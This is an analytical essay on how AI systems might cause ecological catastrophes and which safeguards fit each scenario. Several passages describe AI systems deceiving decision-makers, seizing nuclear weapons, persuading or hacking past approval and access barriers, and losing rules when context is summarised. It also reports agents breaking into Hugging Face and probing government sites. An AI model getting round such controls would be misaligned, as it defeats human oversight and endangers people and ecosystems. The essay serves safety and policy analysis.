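The physical means for nuclear war already exist. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and no further scientific discovery is needed. An AI system would lack only the authority to launch them. RAND considered three ways it might get around this: a government could deliberately include AI in its decisions about nuclear weapons, the system could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. Deceiving a president or breaking into launch systems would take great skill, but being put in charge would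 take none, as Critch's story of the faulty attack detector illustrates.

The Observatory points out that RAND considers deception and unauthorised control serious risks but not extinction threats, because a single nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. This offers little reassurance about ecosystems, since a species that lives in one forest may not survive ten cold, dark years even if humanity does.

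### Potent greenhouse gases

Some industrial chemicals are much stronger greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few hundred million tonnes of these chemicals would heat the Earth until people had nowhere left to live. Factories make more than that weight of plastic each year.

RAND's quantity is large enough to drive people from their last refuges, so a smaller quantity would probably cause a mass extinction. People can build cooled shelters and grow food indoors, but most plants and animals would have to survive outdoors, and many could not move towards the poles fast enough. The full quantity would probably kill most large plants and animals on land. The deep sea would warm more slowly, and many microbes would survive.

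Making 300 million tonnes would be harder than the comparison with plastic suggests. When production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known gases of this kind, peaked in the late 1980s, factories worldwide made roughly a million tonnes a year. At that rate, it would take about 300 years to make enough. Finishing in ten years would need an industry about thirty times as large, with the mines, power stations and chemical plants to supply it.

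Emissions on this scale would also be very hard to hide. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs because they were destroying the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that annual emissions of one of them had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although production was supposed to have ended. A year later they traced much of the rise to eastern China. A system that released 300 million tonnes of gas over ten years would emit more than 2,000 times that increase each year. The illegal emissions went unreported for several years, but a release this large would show up much sooner. The system could store the gas before releasing it, as RAND imagines, but then it would have to hide the stores as well as the factories.

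Better planning would help a system disguise orders and deceive inspectors, but it would do much less to reduce the number of factories needed. Chemists worked out how to make such gases long ago. The scarce factors here are therefore physical means and, as long as people can intervene, secrecy. If the system already had lasting control, as the Observatory supposes, it would no longer need secrecy, but it would still need the factories.

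This scenario also depends heavily on goals. Making hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas in order to release it earns no money, so companies would have no reason to drift into doing so, unlike the companies in Critch's production web. Gas made for sale could leak, but customers would have little use for so much.

### Organisms that spread by themselves

A self-spreading organism needs very little equipment once it exists, because it copies itself. RAND had difficulty seeing how a pathogen could kill everyone, because some people would escape it. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. The same death rate would leave one survivor in a species of ten thousand, and many wild species are that small.

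Most pathogens infect a limited range of hosts. Even the chytrid fungus, which has devastated amphibians, has not done the same to birds, mammals or fish. To cause a mass extinction by ordinary disease, an AI system would probably need many pathogens, each able to wipe out a different group of species. No such collection is known to exist in nature or in any laboratory.

Mirror bacteria might not have this limitation. Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. None exists, and one is very unlikely to arise naturally.

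*Confronting risks of mirror life*, a December 2024 article in *Science* by Adamala and 37 other scientists, warned against creating mirror bacteria. Some of the group had previously hoped to make mirror cells. Their main concern is that immune systems, which recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, might respond too weakly to a mirror bacterium to stop an infection in people, other animals or plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror one, and many of the tiny predators that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. If it also found enough food, it might spread through many ecosystems. Doctors might develop treatments for people, but nobody could treat every wild animal and plant.

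Nobody has tested this danger directly, because the obvious test would be to make the organism. The warning relies on experiments with individual mirror molecules and on what biologists know about immunity. An important uncertainty is whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food. Most nutrients made by living things would have the wrong handedness for it, so it might grow slowly or not at all in many places. The article concludes that the risk is serious enough that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows they are safe.

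Adamala and colleagues thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which work to restrict. Most of the disagreement is about earlier steps, because individual mirror molecules can be useful as medicines and cannot reproduce.

Knowledge is scarcer here than in any scenario that uses existing technology. A single laboratory might hold all the equipment, and a successful organism would spread without more ships, factories or staff. A system that could solve the remaining scientific problems would therefore have overcome most of what prevents this catastrophe. But it could not solve them by thought alone, because Kelly's point about experiments applies strongly to a cell that nobody has ever made. The beginners in Hong's trial struggled with far simpler biology,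 even with a language model's advice. Skilled people would have to do the work or build machines that could, and any of those people might refuse.

### Machines that copy themselves

In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas published *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*. "Ecophagy" means the eating of ecosystems. In this scenario, often called "grey goo", microscopic robots turn living matter into copies of themselves. If nobody stopped them, they could consume all of it and end complex life.

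Freitas calculated how fast robots could convert the world's living matter. They would have to travel, find energy and obtain the right chemical elements, and living things would resist them. Heat would also limit their speed, because taking molecules apart and reassembling them would release a lot of it. He assumed about 100 million joules for every kilogram converted. If the world holds roughly a million billion kilograms of living matter, converting all of it within a day would release heat nearly ten times as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight, which would probably destroy the machines.

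Slower robots could go further. Freitas estimated that robots which added about 4°C to global warming would need some twenty months to finish. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. Robots that were slower still would give off less heat per day, so monitors would have to look for the machines themselves. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could catch every version he examined early enough for people to respond, but only if they had defences ready, since they might detect the machines and be unable to destroy them.

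Nobody has built a self-copying robot of this kind or knows whether one could outcompete bacteria, which have evolved for billions of years to copy themselves from whatever is around. Eric Drexler, who introduced the idea of grey goo in the 1980s, and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that factories would not need such robots to make things at very small scales. If so, companies would have little reason to develop them, and they would probably exist only if somebody built them on purpose.

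In ecophagy, the consumption of ecosystems by self-replicating machines, the scarce factor is the design. A working machine would supply its own physical means, much as a living organism does, so this is the clearest case in which a great enough intelligence could substitute for equipment. It is also the case with the least evidence that the catastrophe is possible, so someone who ranks intelligence first because of ecophagy is relying on an invention that may never work.

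### Unchecked industrial growth

Ordinary industry needs no such invention, and its heat could eventually make it dangerous too. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. This heat currently affects the global climate far less than the carbon dioxide from burning fuel does, but it would matter if energy use grew enough.

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface and over day and night. Across its 510 million square kilometres, that is about 122,000 terawatts (TW), or trillion watts. People use about 20 TW. The table shows what happens if human energy use keeps doubling.

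| Doublings | Energy use (TW) | Heat (watts per square metre) | Years, doubling every 30 years | Years, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.16 | 60 | 2 |
| 4 | 320 | 0.6 | 120 | 4 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | 180 | 6 |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 240 | 8 |

After six doublings, industry would add about 2.5 watts per square metre, or about 1%, to the energy that the Earth absorbs. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 extra watts per square metre and would eventually warm the world by roughly 3°C. By the same rule, industry's heat would warm it by about 2°C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. Two more doublings of that heat would cause nearly 8°C of warming, if the rule still held for such a large change.

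A doubling time of 30 years is close to the average since the mid-1960s. At that pace, six doublings would take 180 years, giving people several generations to change course. At the one-year doubling time estimated for robots that build robots, the same growth would take six years. The oceans would delay the warming, so much of it would still be to come when industry reached that size. Unlike warming from carbon dioxide, though, this heating would stop soon after the machines did.

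Fossil fuels could not support such growth, because all known reserves would supply 1,280 TW for only about a year. Burning them would also change the climate drastically. Nuclear power could in principle support more growth, but all of its heat would be additional. Solar panels would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. They add some where they are darker than the surface they cover, as in a bright desert.

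But solar panels need land. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over the year and including the gaps between panels. At that rate, 1,280 TW would take 128 million square kilometres, nearly all the land that isn't under ice. Efficient panels packed edge to edge might produce 40 watts per square metre and fit into an area slightly larger than Africa. Industry could put some panels at sea or in space, but on land it would have to choose between adding heat and taking over habitat. It would also need room for mines, factories and waste, which could ruin many ecosystems long before heat did.

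AI still uses little energy on this scale. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those that don't run AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total. That averages 0.047 TW, or about a quarter of one percent of human energy use. The agency expected data centres' electricity use to reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies a doubling every five years. Even at that pace, they would take nearly fifteen doublings, or about 75 years, to reach 1,280 TW. Their heat doesn't threaten the global climate today, though their carbon emissions add to warming and their demand for water and land can harm nearby ecosystems.

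Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces how several kinds of catastrophe might develop. He identifies superintelligence as the hazard in a sudden AI takeover, and energy-hungry data centres as the hazard in environmental harm. He describes the data-centre hazard as "not tied to AI model capabilities" and compares it with the CFCs in refrigerators, which damaged the ozone layer although nobody intended it. Chin is right that a data centre warms the air however capable its models are. But companies build data centres because customers will pay for what the models can do, so more capable models can lead to more data centres.

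For industry as a whole, the scarce factor now is equipment, especially machines that can replace human labour. Energy and land would become scarce later. Intelligence might shorten industry's doubling time by producing better robots, and the difference between a doubling time of 180 years and one of six is large. It could also reduce the energy needed to make each product, but this would protect ecosystems only if people or machines didn't use the saved energy to produce more.

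### The scenarios side by side

A factor that is scarce now may not stay scarce. If a government gave an AI system command of its missiles, the system would no longer lack the authority to launch them, and the damage would depend largely on how much burnable material cities contain. In the table, "measured" means counted or observed, and "calculated" means derived from a model or arithmetic. Every entry in the last column is a judgement.

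| Scenario | Ecological effect | Physical scale | Scarcest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | 28–51% of animal species lost, against 12–33% without a war (calculated) | More than 12,000 existing warheads (measured) | Authority to launch (judgement) |
| Potent greenhouse gases | Mass extinction or worse (judgement) | A few hundred million tonnes (calculated) | Factories, and secrecy while people can intervene (judgement) |
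| Mirror bacteria | Many animals and plants at risk (judgement) | Possibly one laboratory (judgement) | Knowledge, including skill gained by experiment (judgement) |
| Self-copying machines | End of complex life if nobody stops them (judgement) | One working machine (judgement) | A design that works (judgement) |
| Industrial growth | 2.5 watts per square metre of heat, or the loss of a vast area of land (calculated) | 64 times today's energy use (calculated) | Machines that replace labour, then energy and land (judgement) |

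## Which safeguards each answer puts first

Someone who thinks intelligence is the main driver would first put safeguards on the AI models. If a good enough planner can eventually talk, buy or hack its way to ships and factories, limits on its access only delay it. On this view, developers should hold back the most capable systems until they have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match what people want.

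Someone who thinks physical means are the main driver would put safeguards at the points where a decision becomes a physical change, such as an order for DNA, a command to a chemical plant or the purchase of a ship. There are far fewer of these points than possible plans. Even a badly planned fishing fleet needs ships, so these safeguards also help against systems that no intelligence test would flag.

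Someone who refuses to rank the two factors would guard whatever is scarce in each scenario. For nuclear winter, this is the authority to launch; for potent greenhouse gases, it is the factories; and for mirror bacteria, it is the knowledge of how to make them. This approach spends money where it does the most good, but it does not protect against a scenario nobody has thought of, whereas a limit on AI capability might.

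Chin distinguishes "upstream" measures, which act on AI development, from "downstream" measures, which act on what happens once a system is in use. For a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, he places the measures mainly upstream, including a halt to development near dangerous levels. He places most of them downstream when AI gradually displaces workers, because people want the systems precisely for their ability to do useful work. He favours starting upstream on grounds of cost, but thinks upstream measures alone are not enough.

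### A worked example

Suppose an AI system does serious damage only if it has a harmful goal, is capable enough to act on it, and gains access to the necessary equipment. Let the chance of a harmful goal be 0.2, the chance that a system with such a goal is capable enough be 0.5, and the chance that a capable one gains access be 0.4. The risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04. These numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between them matter.

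| Measures taken | Harmful goal | Capable | Access, given capable | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Access barrier that holds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Access barrier that a more capable system mostly gets past | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.036 |
| Capability limit | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Capability limit and a barrier that systems mostly get past | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.018 |
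| Capability limit and a barrier that holds | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Halving any of the three chances halves the risk, so multiplying them gives no reason to prefer either side's safeguards. The choice depends on whether the reduction lasts. If a more capable system regains most of the access it lost, the barrier cuts the risk by 0.004 instead of 0.02. It would then be worth building only if it cost less than a fifth of the most a government would pay for a lasting barrier.

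The last two rows support the intelligence view. A capability limit may keep systems too weak to get past the access barrier, in which case the two measures together reduce the risk to 0.01. This is why people who hold that view want to solve alignment before access barriers fail.

But the example leaves out crude systems, which can empty a bay of fish without a harmful goal or much ability. Access barriers work best against these systems, because a crude system can't bribe anyone to get past them. The example also assumes that a system has to overcome barriers to gain access. If owners give a system control of their ships because it is profitable, a barrier designed to stop cunning planners makes no difference.

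### Barriers that a planner can get past

A fishing company could restrict its AI adviser in several ways. The cheapest is an instruction, such as a rule that the adviser must ask before it changes a ship's course. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can lose such a rule without any attack. When a long task fills the agent's working memory, the software summarises the earlier text to make room, and the summary may leave out the rule.

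If an AI advises a fishing company, requiring a manager's approval helps, but a persuasive adviser may get it every time. A spending limit is also less effective if the adviser can persuade someone else to pay. A winch built so that it cannot lower nets inside a protected area is much harder to get around, because messages can't change how it works. Someone would have to board each ship with tools to alter it, which takes time and gives other people a chance to notice. Not owning the ships is a stronger barrier than any of these.

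Even physical barriers usually have someone who can open them, so their value depends on how many people a planner would have to win over and whether the same trick would work on all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend stronger authorisation for more consequential actions, using checks that don't share the same weaknesses. If two inspectors each miss one bad plan in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad plan in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same AI-written estimate of the fish stock, they may miss the same plans, and as many as one in ten could get through.

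An inspector also needs enough information, enough time and a real ability to refuse. A fishing company's right to switch off its AI adviser is of little use if nobody left at the company can plan a voyage. In that case, employing a few trained navigators may protect the fish better than adding another layer of approval.

Engineers have a method for finding where such controls could fail. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to systems that contain AI. They treat a system as a loop in which a controller sends commands through actuators to some process, and sensors report what happened. In a fishing fleet, the controller chooses the routes, the ships and nets are the actuators, the fish population is the process, and catch reports serve as sensors. Control is lost when the system leaves its safe limits,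 for example when the fleet catches fish faster than they reproduce.

A system can cause harm even when every part works as its makers intended. If catch reports arrive three months late, the controller will keep sending ships to a fish stock that has already shrunk. Faster reports would help any controller, while a more intelligent controller would help only if it could work out the delay. The method is of little use yet against Critch's production web, because Barrett and colleagues set aside systems with many AI agents or no single controller. They also leave open whether anyone should build more capable systems.

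### Measures in place in late 2026

Five kinds of safeguard already exist in some form. Only some of them have legal force.

| Measure | Main cost | Coverage | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds and pauses | Delayed products and lost revenue | The most capable models of a few developers | Crude systems, and competitors that carry on |
| Screening of DNA orders | Expert time spent on suspicious orders | Most large commercial suppliers | Natural organisms, and suppliers that don't screen |
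| Limits on AI control of infrastructure | Slower decisions and more staff | Mainly utilities, transport and machinery | Most fishing, logging and land clearance |
| Monitoring of greenhouse gases | Measuring stations and laboratories | Gases already in the air | Stored gas, and regions without stations |
| Restraint on mirror life | Some research given up | Scientists and funders who agree to it | Anyone who does not |

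#### Capability thresholds and pauses

In their safety frameworks, AI developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires such frameworks from developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers choose their own thresholds and must follow the framework they publish, but the law doesn't require them to stop at any particular level of ability.

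Chin reports that the industry agrees on three areas to test: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. None concerns ecosystems directly, though a test for biological weapons might identify a model that could help design a dangerous organism.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI responded by limiting the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers when it released the model, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

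OpenAI went further in 2026 by pausing training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company had paused again and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

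These events give the intelligence view some support, because OpenAI turned to limits on capability after its limits on access failed. But the pauses were voluntary and applied to only one company. Anthropic dropped its own pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A pause also holds back harmless uses, and it does not affect systems already steering ships.

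#### Screening of DNA orders

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good example of guarding a physical step, since a design for an organism can't be carried out until somebody makes the DNA. Laboratories buy much of their synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Many suppliers compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refer suspicious orders to an expert. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium estimates that its members, who have agreed to screen, have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

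Screening in the United States has been largely voluntary. A 2024 federal framework would have required government-funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed that deadline.

AI has also made screening harder. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that some screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work as toxins. Better models weakened screening and people then repaired it, much as the worked example would suggest, but the repair depended on well-meaning researchers finding the flaw first.

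The lists of dangerous sequences mostly cover diseases of people, livestock and crops, and might not include an organism that harmed only wild frogs. The chytrid fungus reached new continents without anyone ordering its DNA, so border inspections and rules on the animal trade would have done more to stop it than screening DNA orders.

#### Limits on AI control of infrastructure and machinery

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and AI in some industrial machinery. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Human oversight takes staff time, and a person who has to approve each step may be too slow in an emergency.

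Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them and changed the rules on machinery. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The list of high-risk uses belongs to a law about people's safety, so it understandably has no category for fishing, logging or clearing land, the activities that have damaged ecosystems most. It probably wouldn't cover an AI adviser that chose the routes of a thousand trawlers, though it could cover a much simpler program that regulates a town's water pressure.

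For nuclear weapons, where the scarce factor is authority, the main safeguard is a November 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents that humans should keep control over any decision to use them. Keeping that promise requires almost nothing of either country, but the statement provides no means of inspection, and a human who has five minutes to judge an AI system's warning has little real control.

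#### Monitoring of potent greenhouse gases

Two scientific networks that measure industrial gases in the air from stations around the world exposed the illegal CFC emissions, which fell soon afterwards. Researchers could locate the Chinese source because stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be downwind, but they could not trace the whole rise in emissions because large parts of the world have no station close enough.

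Monitoring is inexpensive for the protection it gives, and an AI system could not use persuasion to change a gas detector's readings. It could try to deceive the people who interpret the readings, but this would work only if independent laboratories all made the same error. The main weakness is that a station detects a gas only after somebody has released it. Factory inspections could find a large stockpile earlier. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, also omits some very long-lived greenhouse gases, and countries mostly report their own emissions of these gases.

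#### Restraint on mirror life

For mirror bacteria, the obvious safeguard is not to develop the knowledge still needed to make them. At present, this depends mainly on scientists declining to do the work and funders declining to pay for it. Little is lost as long as they don't restrict useful research on individual mirror molecules, but one determined laboratory could undo the restraint.

People's restraint also becomes a weaker safeguard as AI improves. When the work takes dozens of specialists, any of them can refuse or warn others, but fewer people would have that chance if AI systems and an automated laboratory could replace most of them. Automated laboratories could therefore still have a person check unusual projects, even where a machine could do every step.

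### Whether ecological harm counts in law

Suppose an AI system running a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and poisons a river. All the fish die, nobody is hurt, and property damage comes to $20 million. Whether the developer has to report this depends on which law applies.

Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to "serious harm to property or the environment" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The damage to the river would therefore count if the system were high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) takes its test of seriousness from EU environmental crime law, so an investigator would consider the river's earlier condition, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it can be reversed.

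The draft also covers harm that results when people act on an AI system's errors. Its examples include a doctor who relies on a faulty AI analysis and gives the wrong treatment. By the same reasoning, a captain who followed a faulty AI estimate of the fish stock could be part of a reportable incident, if the harm would not have happened without the fault.

Under the EU AI Act, a company has fifteen days to report environmental harm, compared with ten for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Contaminated water can help show that such a disruption is irreversible, so a company might have two days to report a spill that shut down a city's water supply but fifteen to report one that killed only fish. The reporting template for the most powerful general-purpose models, reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also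 sets a fifteen-day deadline for environmental harm.

A more serious gap is harm from AI systems that work as intended. The draft treats a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended, and an incident as an unplanned deviation. If a fleet controller caught exactly as many fish as its owner wanted, neither would have occurred, however few fish remained. The draft also quotes a wider definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which fits gradual ecological damage better because it includes the ordinary use of an AI system and a series of events as well as a single one.

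Elsewhere, the AI Act leaves the environment out of its definition of "systemic risk", the danger that justifies extra duties for the most powerful models. The definition names public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A court might decide that the collapse of a marine ecosystem harms society as a whole, but the Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to test a model for that risk.

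California's SB 53 doesn't mention ecological harm in its definition of "catastrophic risk". It covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade control, or commit a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. The poisoned river would fall far short. Wild fish in the open sea generally belong to nobody, so even the loss of an entire species might not count unless it reduced the value of something people own, such as fishing rights.

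Nature appears in the law's opening findings only in connection with AI's benefits for wildfire prevention and climate science. From 2027, a state department must review every year whether the law's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" are up to date, but the required review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), has the same gap. The two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Their size thresholds for models and developers also match, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws therefore apply only to very large models.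 This suits someone who sees intelligence as the main risk, but it leaves crude systems that control large machines to other laws.

Those other laws, such as fishing quotas, pollution limits and protections for endangered species, apply whether a person or an AI system planned the damage. Extending them to fleets that AI directs may protect more wildlife than adding the word "environment" to an AI law. An AI law could add early warning, because a developer that had to report ecological incidents might notice the same fault in a hundred fleets before they had all overfished.

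### Penalties for side effects

Limits on capability and access leave a system's goals as they are. Another approach is to train the system to leave its surroundings mostly undisturbed, whatever task it has. In its simplest form, the system maximises its ordinary reward R minus a penalty:

score = R − λ × D

Here D measures how much the system changes the world, and λ sets how heavily that change counts. Suppose a trawler can take a route across a reef, with a catch worth 100 and damage of 30, or a longer route, with a catch worth 80 and damage of 5. With λ at 0.5, the reef route scores 85 and the longer one 77.5, so the system crosses the reef. With λ at 1, the scores are 70 and 75, so it takes the longer route. Once λ exceeds 16, both scores fall below zero and the best choice is to stay in port.

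The difficult part is choosing D. If D measures every change from the starting state, the system has a reason to prevent natural changes too, such as a seasonal flood that a wetland needs. D can avoid this problem by comparing the world with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes penalising a system for making states unreachable that would otherwise have stayed reachable. This suits ecosystems well because extinction cannot be reversed.

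Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested a related idea in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agents worked in a simple simulated world where patterns of living cells grow, spread and die, and where a careless agent can easily wreck the patterns while pursuing a goal. The researchers penalised each agent for changing its ability to achieve one randomly generated extra goal. The agents still completed their tasks and did less damage, although nobody had told them which patterns to protect.

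A penalty is much harder to apply in a real sea, because nobody can simulate the sea accurately enough to know what would have happened without the fleet. It also protects only what somebody measures, and few people were monitoring frog populations when the chytrid fungus arrived.

Small effects add up. If 1,000 ships each remove 0.05% of a fish stock, together they take half of it. If each ship calculates its own penalty, all of them might still sail. The owners would need a shared limit on the total catch, which is an ordinary fishing quota.

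The penalty can also discourage useful work. Removing rats from an island to save its seabirds is a large and permanent change, so a cautious system might refuse to do it. Someone would have to make an exception, and exceptions can be abused. The penalty also doesn't restrain an owner who leaves it out because ships without it catch more.

Tests of AI agents offer little reassurance so far. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings. A fishing company couldn't safely conclude from a good score on one test that a model would avoid side effects at sea. In the survey's category "environment and ecosystem risks", "ecosystem" means the tools and services that an agent uses, so testing whether a model would protect a reef would require a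 different kind of benchmark.

### Whether access limits would cost nature more than they save

The best objection to restricting AI's access to physical means is that it could hinder conservation. AI could help protect ecosystems, but it can't plant a tree or run an electricity grid without that access. People are already damaging ecosystems badly without AI, so limits that delay a useful tool also do harm.

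Much of this help requires only information. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), used machine learning to find ships in satellite images and estimated that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems. Their software did not control any ships. Access limits can allow such work if they distinguish between reading data, recommending an action and carrying it out, as Sienicki and Sienicki suggest.

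Other uses do need physical access. Engineers in Australia have built an underwater robot that recognises crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and kills them by injection. Requiring a human to approve every injection would defeat much of the robot's purpose on a reef with thousands of starfish. Letting it work alone in a marked area with a limited supply of injections would be more practical. The supply would cap the number of animals a software error could kill before the robot had to return to its operators.

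Clean energy is a harder case because the equipment that could do the most good is also the most dangerous to lose control of. Suppose that letting AI run electricity grids cut the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, about 38 billion tonnes a year, by 1%. Each year of delay would then add about 380 million tonnes, roughly Australia's annual emissions from fossil fuels. A regulator would have to weigh that against the chance that a faulty or hostile system could black out several countries at once.

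Limits on capability also give up benefits, often more than limits on access do. A pause in training delays every future use of a model, including uses that only involve reading satellite images. An access limit can apply to one machine in one place, and the machine's owner can loosen it after a few years of good results. But some ecosystems may not survive that long, and a reef that dies while regulators are testing a robot is as great a loss as one that the robot destroys by mistake.
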